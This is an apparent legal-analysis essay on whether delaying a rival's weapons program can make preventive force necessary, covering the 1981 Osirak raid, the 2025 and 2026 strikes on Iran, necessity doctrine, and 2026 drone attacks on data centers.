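Blum himself estimated, however, that Iraq would not be able to make nuclear weapons until the mid-1980s. The summer 1981 deadline was only the last date for bombing the reactor without fallout. The risk of fallout was a good reason to strike early if Israel had to strike at all, but it did not show that diplomacy would fail before Iraq could build a weapon.

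Blum also pointed out that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had never signed an armistice. He thought it absurd for Iraq to prepare for war and then complain when Israel defended itself. Algeria's ambassador replied that a state of war brings obligations. Olara Otunnu of Uganda, speaking on 15 June at the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), called the idea that a state of war justifies everything "a heresy". He added that the General Assembly's definition of aggression covers bombardment "regardless of a declaration of war".

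Otunnu objected mainly that Iraq had not attacked Israel. He also cited the *Caroline* test, and said that Israel could not claim it had "no moment for deliberation" when it had planned and rehearsed the raid for months. That second point is weak, because a government can prepare a strike long before it decides that it has no alternative. Blum answered four days later that it was absurd to apply a rule from the 1830s to a state facing nuclear destruction. Spain's ambassador, Jaime de Piniés, rejected any right to preventive action, because such a right would make one state "judge, party and policeman" over another.

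On this view, the raid would have been unlawful however hard Israel had tried to negotiate. Japan and the United States objected instead that Israel had not tried hard enough. Japan's ambassador said that if Israel doubted the inspectors' findings, it should have used peaceful means such as taking the matter to the IAEA. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), on 19 June, that "diplomatic means available to Israel had not been exhausted". She did not say which means were left. She also quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". Sincere belief would not be enough under the objective standard that the International Court of Justice later applied in *Oil Platforms*. Kirkpatrick's objection left room for a strike after diplomacy had failed, and in 2025 the United States claimed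 to be in that position.

Blum replied to those who trusted the inspectors that IAEA inspections were too easy to evade. Drawing on a memorandum by three French scientists, he said that inspectors gave advance notice, came only a few times a year and saw only what a state had declared. A state could also reject individual inspectors. Iraq's secret program later proved him right about undeclared sites. But these gaps were as much a reason to demand stricter inspections as to bomb the one reactor that inspectors could visit.

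The British ambassador, Sir Anthony Parsons, came closest to addressing delay directly. He said that Iraq had not attacked Israel and that there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defense". He then responded to the suggestion that governments were privately relieved because Iraq would now have to wait longer for a nuclear weapon. He said his own government was not relieved, because it did not believe that Iraq could make the material for a bomb. He did not say whether delaying a real weapons program would have changed the legal answer.

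Others in the debate doubted that a delay would last. Lebanon's ambassador quoted a New York Times article saying that the raid might delay one country's weapons project but would not keep the technology out of the Middle East. France's ambassador said that a country wanting a bomb would not choose a reactor like Osirak, since it could buy centrifuges or build a reactor that ran on natural uranium. He was defending the French sale, but Iraq later bought centrifuge technology and planned a natural-uranium reactor. Iraq's foreign minister told the Council that Menachem Begin had promised at a press conference to do everything possible to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it, so Begin evidently did not expect one raid to be enough.

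French officials had said that Osirak could make about five kilograms of plutonium a year, half of what others had estimated, so Iraq would have needed somewhat longer to collect enough for a bomb. Blum asked whether anyone seriously believed it made an essential difference if Iraq took a year or "a few months longer". By that reasoning, a raid that delayed Iraq by only a few months would not have achieved much.

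On 19 June all fifteen members of the Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. It "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and calls on Israel not to repeat it. It also recognises Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and to "appropriate redress" for the damage, and calls on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection. Iraq had asked for mandatory sanctions, but the resolution contains none.

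The resolution quotes the Charter's ban on force and notes that inspections in Iraq had been satisfactory. It does not mention diplomacy, imminence or delay, or say whether the raid was unlawful because there was no armed attack or because Israel had alternatives. The members who voted for it disagreed on that point. The resolution is strong evidence that a state may not bomb an inspected reactor years before any weapon exists, but much weaker evidence about cases where inspections have broken down.

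### Israel's last window in June 2025

Iran was such a case, at least in part. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The United States and Iran had been negotiating since April, with Oman mediating, and had planned another round for 15 June. On the night of 12 June Israel began bombing nuclear sites, missile forces, military commanders and nuclear scientists across Iran.

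Israel told the Security Council in a letter dated 17 June that the operation was "a measure of last resort". It said that diplomacy had failed and that this was "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. It cited a "critical development" in a covert Iranian weapons program. According to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, Israel has kept most of the intelligence behind this claim secret. News reports at the time said that Iran was preparing, under cover of the talks, to test the assembly of a weapon. American intelligence agencies had assessed earlier that year that Iran could turn its enriched uranium into bomb-grade material within days. But they thought Iran had not decided to build a weapon and would need at least a year to make a warhead for a missile.

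According to a Völkerrechtsblog article, Israel's argument could succeed only if Iran's leaders had irrevocably committed themselves to attacking Israel with a nuclear weapon once they had one, and if the strikes were the last feasible chance to stop them, with no peaceful alternative left. The article found no public evidence of either condition.

Adil Haque, an American law professor, thought the first claim both unproven and implausible. In Just Security's *Indefensible*, he pointed out that Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and would retaliate, and that experts on Iran agree its leaders care above all about their regime's survival. Israel's letter quoted Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, calling Israel a "cancerous tumor" that must be eradicated. Haque replied that if vile statements could justify force, humanity would not have survived the Cold War. He described Iran's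 missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024 as unlawful reprisals for particular Israeli operations, not as signs that another attack was coming.

On whether peaceful means had been exhausted, Israel's ambassador told the Council on 13 June that Iran had obstructed inspectors and "made false concessions during extended negotiations". A scholars' petition published by Völkerrechtsblog counters this with a 17 June statement by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. The planned talks are an even greater problem for Israel's argument. According to the Arms Control Association, as reported by DT Next, the strikes disrupted them and Iranian officials accused Washington of bad faith as a result. Iran may have been stalling, but Israel had to show that the next round was bound to fail, and it gave the Council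 no evidence of that.

Two Israeli law professors, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, were more sympathetic to Israel. In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, they argued that the prospects for a deal had dimmed and noted that President Trump's 60-day deadline for Iran had expired. But the expiry of one side's deadline does not show that negotiations have failed, and the United States kept negotiating after setting this one.

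Cohen and Shany also explained why Israel attacked when it did. Israeli aircraft had badly damaged Iran's air defences the previous October, leaving an opening until Iran repaired them. Israel had also crippled Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed group, so it had less to fear from retaliation. These are good military reasons for attacking in June, but they concern how easily Israel could strike, not how soon Iran could. The last-window argument depends on treating the two as the same, but a state may lose its chance to strike long before its rival is ready to attack.

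The argument also has few supporters among governments. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) lists four states in favour of the test (the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel) and treats the views of the other 190 as an open question. According to Middle East Eye's summary of his article, Marko Milanovic wrote that most international lawyers regard preventive self-defence as "legally untenable" and that the Israeli attack was "almost certainly illegal".

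Governments reacted less clearly than the lawyers did. The United States, France and Germany responded to the attack by reaffirming Israel's right to defend itself, whereas the American and French governments had condemned the raid on Osirak. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned the new attack. At the United Nations' *9936th Meeting (PM)*, Algeria's representative said that the only thing pre-emptive action could prevent was peace. Several other members called for a return to diplomacy, which Haque reads as implying that force was unnecessary. He is probably reading too much into these calls, because a government can call for talks without taking a position on the law. The Western statements are equally poor evidence for Israel, because they affirm a right that nobody disputes. The dispute was about whether Israel could use that right on 13 June.

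### The claim that a war was already under way

Israel also made an argument that did not depend on a future nuclear attack. On 18 June its deputy attorney general wrote that Israel had launched the operation as part of an ongoing armed conflict, which Iran had waged for years directly and through the armed groups it supports. Cohen and Shany had already developed this argument. They agreed with Milanovic that a strike against a threat that was not imminent would probably be unlawful. But Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and militias in Syria and Iraq had been attacking Israel since October 2023, and Iran itself had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel on two occasions in 2024. Cohen and Shany saw these attacks as part of one war, and the June 2025 operation as an escalation of it.

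The rule of last resort matters much less if a strike is part of a war already under way. The late Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein held that necessity and proportionality govern only a state's first decision to use force, not each later attack. On his view, a state already at war could strike a rival's weapons program whenever the program recovered, without showing each time that diplomacy had failed. Cohen and Shany rejected this view and preferred the more common one, that a state must satisfy both conditions throughout the conflict. They would still let a state already fighting in self-defence act earlier against a growing danger than a state at peace could.

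Haque replied that the argument confuses an armed conflict with an armed attack. An armed conflict triggers the laws that protect civilians and prisoners, which can keep applying through long lulls in the fighting, but it gives neither side permission to attack. Otherwise Iran could lawfully have bombed Israel before 12 June, which nobody on Israel's side would accept. Otunnu gave Blum much the same answer in 1981. Haque added that even if Iran was responsible for the attacks by Hezbollah and the Houthis, Israel did not aim its strikes at those groups or at Iran's supply lines to them, and that missiles from Yemen cannot justify bombing nuclear facilities in Iran.

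This last objection seems the most serious. Even if Iran was part of the same war, Cohen and Shany still have to connect an enrichment plant with the rockets that Israel was entitled to stop. They answered that a state at war may take account of a dramatic change in the danger it faces. That again raises the question of whether Iran was about to build a weapon, and the evidence on that was as thin for this argument as for the last-window argument.

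Cohen and Shany, who defended the strikes, also considered the possibility that the strikes would not destroy Iran's program. They thought the right of self-defence cannot depend on the chance of success, since Poland was entitled to resist the German invasion in 1939 although it was certain to lose. They added that the strikes might still delay the program or make Iran more flexible in negotiations, which is the closest they came to defending delay as a reason to strike. Poland, however, was resisting an attack that had already begun, so it could justify its resistance by that attack rather than by the benefits of resisting.

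### The American claim

On 22 June American bombers and submarine-launched missiles hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) invokes collective self-defence, the right of one state to help another that is defending itself. It calls the strikes necessary and proportionate, says they were "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme", and maintains that "peaceful measures were exhausted" because Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith or stop enriching uranium. It also mentions vital American interests in "eliminating" the program.

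A state can use force in collective self-defence only if the state it is helping has a right to self-defence. An analysis published by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argued that Israel had no right to use force against Iran, so the United States had none either. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) reached the same conclusion and noted that Iran had not separately attacked the United States. An article for the Lieber Institute, at the US Military Academy, also found that the strikes did not qualify as self-defence, and considered other possible justifications for using force against weapons programs. When the Security Council met on the day of the American strikes, Israel was the only state to support them clearly. Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone questioned or rejected their legality.

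The claim to have exhausted peaceful measures is hard to reconcile with US actions. American negotiators had expected to meet the Iranians on 15 June, but Israel's attack prevented the talks. In the week that followed, Trump alternated between talking publicly about more negotiations and about an American strike.

### How long did the June 2025 strikes delay Iran?

Trump said on the night of the American strikes that they had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. Two days later, American news organisations reported a leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, that the strikes had set Iran back only a few months. The White House rejected the assessment. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, then said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in early July a Pentagon spokesman,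 Sean Parnell, put the delay at one to two years.

Israel's Atomic Energy Commission gave a longer estimate, "many years", but said the gain would last only if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. Grossi, whose inspectors knew the sites best, said Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Iran could start a few centrifuges within months and still need years to rebuild everything it had lost. The delay to a bomb is a separate measure that depends mainly on the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the war began, close to bomb grade and enough for several weapons if enriched further. Much of it was probably at Isfahan, where the tunnels were reportedly too deep for the largest American bombs. After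 the strikes, inspectors could not check what had happened to it.

As with Osirak, how long a strike delays a weapon depends on when the state would have had one without the strike. American intelligence had concluded that Iran had not decided to build a weapon, so there was no such date to measure from. An official could reasonably say how long Iran would take to replace the centrifuges, but not how long the strikes had postponed a decision to build a weapon.

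The White House also had an interest in claiming success, and the Israeli commission was assessing a campaign its own government had launched. The defence agency's estimate was less convenient for the people who commissioned it, but its analysts had only a few days' evidence. Most of what officials said fits a setback of between several months and two years in Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale. The delay to a weapon could have been much shorter if Iran had kept the stockpile and a small secret plant.

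### The renewed war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the first ceasefire. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, and Iran retaliated against American forces and allies across the region. By the end of March nearly 2,000 people had died, according to D'Alessandra's (2026) paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*.

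The American government gave several reasons for the war. Trump spoke of ending Iran's nuclear threat and weakening the armed groups it supports, and at times of changing its government. In a letter of 10 March, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, claimed individual self-defence, arguing that Iranian attacks on the United States were part of an armed conflict that had never stopped. He also claimed collective self-defence of Israel. D'Alessandra responds that the claim of individual self-defence is factually wrong, because the two countries were not fighting before 28 February, and that nobody had produced evidence of an imminent Iranian attack.

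Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, offered a different argument on 2 March. He said that Israel was going to attack whatever the United States did and that Iran would then retaliate against American forces, so the United States struck first. Rubio later withdrew the suggestion that Israel had determined the American decision. The Israeli scholar Eliav Lieblich, whom D'Alessandra quotes, explains why the argument fails the test of necessity. A government that takes part in the first attack can stop taking part, and one that has influence over the attacker must use it to prevent the attack. The obvious peaceful alternative was for the United States to press Israel to hold back.

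Cohen and Shany reconstructed Israel's legal case in a second article for Just Security. They thought Israel would argue that Iran's original attack had never ended and that new Iranian measures had opened another last window of opportunity to strike. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed that Iran was renewing its nuclear and missile programs at new sites that Israel would be unable to hit. Cohen and Shany called this the strongest argument available but found it weaker than in 2025, because Israel had reached ceasefires with Iran and Hamas, the fighting with Iran's other allies had declined sharply, and the June strikes had by all accounts set back the nuclear program, making the nuclear threat less imminent.

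This is a problem for anyone who justifies repeated strikes by the time they gain. The more time the first campaign gained, the less urgent the second was and the more time there was to negotiate. American and Iranian negotiators were talking again when the bombing started. Milanovic told Middle East Eye that attacking during negotiations was "hardly a defensive act that was strictly necessary".

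Some writers defended the war as lawful. *Yes, Israel's war with Iran is legal*, published by JPPI, a policy institute in Jerusalem, argues that after decades of proxy war and direct missile attacks, the response is what self-defence was meant to allow. This is the ongoing-war argument again. It barely depends on the state of the nuclear program, so it would justify the campaign equally well whether the June strikes had delayed the program by two months or ten years.

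### Why was there a second campaign?

The second war might mean that the first campaign had failed, that its effects had worn off, or that the attackers now wanted something else.

Netanyahu's claim about new sites and the survival of the enriched uranium both support the view that the June strikes were not enough. But Trump's talk of a nuclear threat contradicted his own statement that the strikes had obliterated it, and D'Alessandra adds that it contradicted the assessments of the IAEA and American intelligence too. Those agencies were the most likely to have noticed if Iran had been close to restoring what it lost, although the IAEA had poor access to the damaged sites.

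The timing of the second campaign does not fit well with the idea that the delay from the first had simply run out. The eight-month gap is plausible if the Defense Intelligence Agency was right, but on the Pentagon's figures Iran should still have been recovering for at least another four months. Netanyahu argued that Israel could not wait for Iran to recover, because by then the new sites would be out of reach. If he was right, a strike can create the next "last opportunity" by driving the program deeper underground, as the raid on Osirak drove Iraq's into secrecy. The second campaign also raises doubts about the first, because Israel had called June 2025 the last opportunity and then found another. Israel could answer that the second opportunity existed only because it had used the first. That may be true, but then "last" meant only the last before the next reconstruction, and a government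 could keep claiming such opportunities for as long as its rival kept rebuilding.

The evidence best supports a change of aims, particularly on the American side. In 2025 the United States said it had acted only against the nuclear program, and it stopped after one night of strikes. In 2026 it joined a long campaign against Iran's missiles and armed forces, and gave Israel intelligence for the strike that killed Khamenei. Israel's aims changed less, since it had already attacked missile forces and commanders in 2025. But its leaders said in 2026 that they would continue until the Iranian government collapsed, a position they later softened.

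The war is therefore poor evidence that states accept repeated strikes to renew a delay. The governments that fought it justified it mainly by citing an existing conflict and a broad range of threats, and said little about how much time they hoped to gain. After two campaigns, the most important part of Iran's nuclear program, its enriched uranium, was still deep underground at the end of March 2026, and the United States was sending more troops to the region, possibly to retrieve it.

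## Is buying time enough to make force necessary?

No court has ruled on a strike that only postponed a danger, and the Security Council debates of 1981 and 2025 did not settle whether such a strike can be necessary. Lawyers therefore have to start from general statements of the necessity rule, which mostly concern peaceful alternatives rather than the force itself.

### The usual test and what it leaves out

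*Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst 2005), known as the Chatham House Principles, followed a questionnaire answered by a dozen lawyers and scholars in Britain. Under Principle 3, a state may use force only if it has no practical alternative "likely to be effective in ending or averting the attack". The test covers negotiation, sanctions, better defences and whatever else the state might have tried. A state that could show they would all fail would pass, even if its own bombing would achieve little.

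Principle 4, on attacks that have not begun, allows force only when waiting any longer would leave the state unable to defend itself effectively. This assumes that striking now would be an effective defence. If it would not, waiting does not cost the state an effective defence.

Only one passage in the Principles directly addresses whether force must be effective to be necessary. It concerns force against an armed group inside a state that is not directly responsible for the group's attacks. In that case, the defender must show that nothing else would meet the attack and also that "this way will do so". The wording closely follows an answer from Colin Warbrick, a law professor at Durham, and Wilmshurst adds that foreign armies do not easily root out terrorist organisations. The Principles contain no such requirement for force against a state that is itself preparing an attack.

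Other statements of the rule also focus on whether the alternatives would work, without examining whether force would. Gardam, in *Necessity, Proportionality and the Use of Force by States*, points out that the Charter makes the Security Council consider, before it turns to force, whether measures short of force would be inadequate or have already proved so. The International Law Association's committee interprets Webster's "no choice of means" as a requirement that force be the "only available effective measures". Taken literally, this means that force has to be effective too, but the committee goes on to discuss only whether the alternatives would have worked.

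The gap makes sense for a country under invasion, like Poland in 1939. Christopher Greenwood, who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, said in Wilmshurst's study that a small state does not act disproportionately by resisting an invasion it cannot defeat, and that state practice does not support the opposite view. This argument does not help a state that bombs an unfinished program, because there is no attack yet to resist.

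### Could another rule require force to work?

The International Court of Justice supports target necessity. According to *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), a summary of the court's judgment, the United States had to show that the platforms were "a legitimate military target open to attack". That depended on how Iran used them, not on how many attacks on shipping their destruction would prevent. The legal scholars Green and Waters also treat limits on targets as a key part of necessity and proportionality, but their concern is whether the target is military. On this evidence, target necessity protects a building that plays no part in the feared attack, but not one that does, even if the rival could replace it in a few months.

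Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, goes further in *Necessity and Proportionality ad bellum*, holding that force which is not "instrumental in warding off or forestalling further attack" is neither necessary nor proportionate. This comes closest to a general requirement that force must work, but it is a scholar's formulation, and a small contribution to the defence might satisfy it.

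Only one version of proportionality helps in judging a strike that would only delay a program. If proportionality means that force may not exceed what the defence needs, a weak strike passes more easily than a powerful one. The International Law Association's committee prefers a balance, in which achieving the legitimate aims of the force must outweigh the harm it does. On that version, a strike that kills a hundred people to gain a year is harder to defend than one that kills as many and ends the danger. Principle 5 of the Chatham House text also calls for a balance, but between the damage done by the force and the harm expected from the attack. That favours a strike that only delays, because it credits the strike with preventing harm that may still come later. Gill rejects any matching of harm against harm.

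The International Court of Justice has compared the scale of a response with the scale of the attack, but has not weighed what the response would achieve. Support for balancing a strike's harm against its benefit therefore comes mainly from scholars, with some from governments. The British Attorney General, for instance, told the House of Lords in 2004 that force must be proportionate to the threat faced. Even a balancing test sets no minimum delay, so a strike that harmed nobody could pass if it delayed the program by a week.

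The clearest requirement of success comes from just-war theory, the philosophical tradition on when war is morally permissible. Most modern versions include both last resort and a reasonable prospect of success. Both criteria also appear in *A more secure world* (2004), a report to the UN Secretary-General by a panel that Anand Panyarachun chaired. The panel proposed five tests for whether military action is legitimate: the seriousness of the threat, the purpose of the action, last resort, proportional means and the balance of consequences. Last resort requires reasonable grounds to believe that other measures will not succeed. The balance of consequences includes whether military action has a reasonable chance of "meeting the threat in question".

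The panel wrote these tests for the Security Council to use when deciding whether to authorise force. It treated self-defence separately, as a question of legality, and required only that the attack be imminent, that no other means would deflect it and that the response be proportionate. It left its success criterion out of its account of self-defence. A critique published by the Hoover Institution describes the same division between when states may lawfully use force and when they should.

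The panel wanted the Council and the General Assembly to adopt the criteria in resolutions. In its resolution after the September 2005 World Summit, the Assembly affirmed that the Charter was sufficient but, as Wilmshurst notes, did not address when a state may use force in self-defence. The criteria would matter if a government asked the Council to authorise a strike, since members could object that a delay does not meet the threat. A government that acts alone in self-defence has no legal duty to satisfy the criteria.

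### Postponing an attack

In a hypothetical case, state B will finish an AI system in 12 months and intends to use it in an armed attack on state A. If A bombs B's data centers today, it delays B by 12 months, to month 24. An agreement that B signed and kept would delay it by 36 months, to month 48.

The most direct defence of the strike is that it averts any attack that would have come during the delay. The right of self-defence lets a state stop an attack without guaranteeing that there will never be another. If an air force destroys bombers on the runway an hour before a raid, nobody calls that pointless because the enemy can buy more. Some lawyers leave room for this view. Warbrick thought that a state facing a campaign of attacks may act to prevent the later ones or to minimise their effects. Gill limits proportionate force to what will forestall further attack "within the reasonably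 proximate future", so a defender does not need to aim at permanent safety.

Whether the argument works depends on when B means to attack.

| B's plan | After the strike | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in month 18 | Cannot attack before month 24 | Cannot attack before month 48 |
| Attack in month 30 | Attacks on schedule | Cannot attack before month 48 |
| Attack as soon as the system is ready, in month 12 | Attacks in month 24 | Attacks in month 48 |

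If B has planned its attack for month 30, the strike achieves nothing, because even with the delay B will have finished the system six months earlier. The strike helps most if B needs to attack at a particular time, perhaps because A will be unusually weak in month 18. B may then have to abandon the plan, and A can fairly claim to have averted an attack.

The case is harder if B will attack whenever it is ready. The strike then moves the attack from month 12 to month 24, and it's not obvious that A has averted anything. If a year's delay counts as averting an attack, so does a day's, and A could justify almost any raid that did some damage. A could reply that the attack in month 24 would be a new attack, but B would be carrying out the same plan with a rebuilt version of the same system.

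A therefore needs evidence that B will attack and evidence of when. Such evidence is hard to get for a system that does not exist yet. A long delay cannot make up for weak evidence of an attack. *The Limited Necessity of Resort to Force* (2016) argues that necessity only restricts force and cannot permit force that the law otherwise forbids.

### Leaving the threat in place

Opponents of the strike can argue that a measure that leaves the threat in place is not necessary to remove it. The reasoning comes from the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, who holds that a claim that force is necessary is incomplete until someone adds what it is "necessary to/for". She concludes that whether a war can achieve its purpose, and to what extent, bears on whether it is justified. The International Court of Justice used similar wording in *Oil Platforms*, holding in a passage quoted by Wilmshurst that measures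 taken in self-defence must have been "necessary for that purpose". The Court did not say whether a measure that fails to achieve the purpose can still be necessary for it.

Warbrick thought buying time could not make force necessary. He took the European Court of Human Rights as a guide, because it examines whether state agents who used lethal force had any alternative, and wrote that the futility of an action is the clearest sign that it was unnecessary. He also warned that human rights categories do not replace state practice on the use of force, so his argument remains one scholar's analogy.

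The argument is most useful against governments that judge force and diplomacy by different standards. Steven Zipperstein and Andrew Tucker defended Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran in JUSTICE (2026), a legal journal, arguing that no critic had offered a credible alternative that would "eliminate the very grave and imminent threat" with less harm. An agreement that limited Iran's enrichment for some years would fail that test. But the strikes failed it too, since Israel and the United States were bombing Iran again eight months later. In the example, A cannot reject the agreement because it will lapse after 36 months and then choose a strike whose effects will last only 12.

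Requiring force to remove the threat completely is too strict, though. Vaughan Lowe, then a professor of international law at Oxford, said in his contribution to Wilmshurst's study that defensive force may aim to reduce a threat to an acceptable level, for example one that ordinary policing can handle. Most wars of self-defence leave the attacker with an army, and it would be odd to call them all unnecessary.

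Lowe's point does not apply very well to a delay. If A destroys nine of B's ten missiles, it faces a smaller attack, but if it only gains a year, it faces an attack of the same size a year later, possibly from a government that has become more determined, as Iraq's did after Osirak. A could reply that a year was all it ever wanted, but it would then have to show that it needed force to get a year.

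### Comparing force with peaceful means

Under Roberto Ago's formula, a state has no justification for force if it could have achieved the same result without it. If a strike would delay B's program by 12 months, and an agreement that B would accept would delay it by 36, the strike is unnecessary, even though neither delay would be permanent.

Ago's formula also shows how to count the benefit of a strike. If the best agreement on offer would delay B by 8 months and a strike would delay it by 12, only the extra 4 months count toward justifying the bombing. Necessity and proportionality are separate questions. Uniacke illustrates the difference with an 1884 English case in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court rejected the claim that the killing was the lesser evil. Similarly, A might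 need force to gain the extra 4 months and still have no right to kill people for them.

A strike can also destroy the better option. If B was ready to sign an agreement and the bombing makes it walk away, A gains 12 months of delay but loses 36, leaving it 24 months worse off.

Agreements are uncertain, and A will say that B might refuse or cheat. Suppose an agreement has a 50 percent chance of holding for 36 months and a 50 percent chance of collapsing at once. On average it yields 18 months of delay, compared with a certain 12 months from the strike. Any chance above one in three would give a longer average delay than the strike. But the average is misleading if A has good evidence of an attack planned for month 18, because the strike would prevent that attack and the agreement would leave an even chance of it.

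So A should compare how likely each option is to stop the attack it fears. Under Chatham House's Principle 3, an alternative that is likely to be effective rules out force, even if force is much more likely to work. If an agreement had a 60 percent chance of holding and a strike had a 90 percent chance of working, A would have to choose the agreement, assuming that "likely" means more likely than not. Uniacke is more permissive. She imagines a rescuer who must break a car window to save overheated children, with either a screwdriver or somebody's valuable antique club. The rescuer may use the club because time is short and the screwdriver is much less reliable, but not if a house brick that would work as well were lying there.

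Much of this disagreement disappears if A can try talks first and strike if they fail. If talks would take three months, A would still have nine months left before B finishes. The choice is hard only if a strike will be impossible after the talks, which is the last-window argument that Israel made in 1981 and 2025. That argument can explain why A must choose today, but it doesn't show that a strike would delay B longer than an agreement would.

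No court has compared delays in this way. This reading rests on Ago's report and the settled rule that peaceful means come first. It is the most defensible of the three readings because it holds force and diplomacy to the same standard.

### Time with a defined use

Time may also matter because of what A will do with it. Suppose A is building defences that will stop B's attack and will be ready in month 20. Without a strike, A is exposed from month 12 to month 20. If a strike holds B back until month 24, A is never exposed, even though B eventually finishes. But if the defences will not be ready until month 30, A is still exposed from month 24 to month 30.

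Article 51 gives some support to the idea that buying time can make force necessary, because it treats self-defence as a temporary measure. A state that strikes to hold off an attack until the Security Council acts, or until an ally arrives, is using the right roughly as the Charter describes it. But this is an inference from the text, and neither Israel nor the United States made the argument to the Council.

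Defining how the delay will be used also makes peaceful means easier to find. If A needs protection only from month 12 to month 20, an eight-month freeze would do, and B might accept one much sooner than it would accept a 36-month agreement. If A says that it is buying time for the Council, it has to explain what the Council could do in the second year that it could not do in the first, when B was still 12 months from finishing.

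Some uses of the time gained should not count toward necessity. If A plans to spend the year preparing another strike, the delay leads only to more force, and A will have to make the case for necessity again in month 24. A lucky event during the delay, such as Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, should not count either.

### Judging before the results are known

A would have to estimate the numbers in all of these comparisons before it struck. Wilmshurst holds that a state can assess necessity only on the facts available at the time, and that it must do so in good faith and on grounds that can be objectively assessed. Malcolm Shaw, a participant in the same study, included what the state should reasonably have known as well as what it did know.

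Osirak shows why the legality of a strike has to be judged before its results are known. The Security Council condemned the raid within two weeks, but documents that bear on its effects were still coming out forty years later. Shaw suspected in 2005 that criticism of the raid had faded from 1990 onwards, presumably because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. In 2011, Braut-Hegghammer's research strengthened the critics' case. If legality depended on outcomes, the raid would have become more lawful in 1990 and then less lawful in 2011.

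In the example, everyone could see B finish its system in month 24, but nobody could ever see whether B would have finished in month 12 without the strike. Wilmshurst makes a related complaint about preventive self-defence, calling it a "fatal flaw" that nobody can judge its lawfulness afterwards, because the threat has not materialised. A reviewer can still check A's files to see whether the evidence at the time supported the claim, without knowing what B would have done.

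Uncertainty about how long a strike would delay the program does not always matter. Suppose A's advisers estimate a delay of between 3 and 24 months, a range no wider than the spread of official estimates after the strikes on Iran in 2025. If the available agreement would delay the program by 36 months, it would do better than even the most optimistic estimate for the strike, so A could not use the uncertainty to justify striking. If the agreement would delay it by 12 months, the answer depends on where in the range the strike's actual delay would probably fall. A government that has to prove its case under the Court's strict and objective standard would need a good reason to assume a delay in the upper half.

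The estimate should also include the rival's reaction. A government considering such a strike now knows what Iraq did after 1981, so by Shaw's standard it should reasonably know that another rival might do the same.

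## How long would destroying chips and data centers delay an AI program?

Drones struck commercial data centers in two wars in 2026, and the repairs since then are the first real evidence of how long such damage lasts.

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel renewed their war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone that hit nearby, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, calls the strikes the first documented deliberate attacks on commercial data centers in a military operation.

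Fire, loss of power and water from firefighting damaged the data centers. In mid-September Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced that it could not restore the data and computing resources that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. After six months AWS was still replacing equipment, and it promised only to give an update "in the coming months" on restoring services.

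Ukraine hit five Russian data centers between 8 and 18 October. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) lists three belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, one belonging to Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte. Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six data centers, but it lost three in four days. The sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data-center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By 11 November most services were running again, although full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex had restored access to about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

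The outlook for Yandex's AI hardware was worse. The three sites housed all of its supercomputers, including Chervonenkis, the most powerful that Russia has disclosed. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) quotes specialists who thought fire, smoke and soot had probably seriously damaged all three machines. They said cleaning the machines could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. They inferred much of this from the buildings' design, and Yandex has said little about the damage. Their point about replacement is better supported because the machines ran on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily buy, as Connor Martin explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

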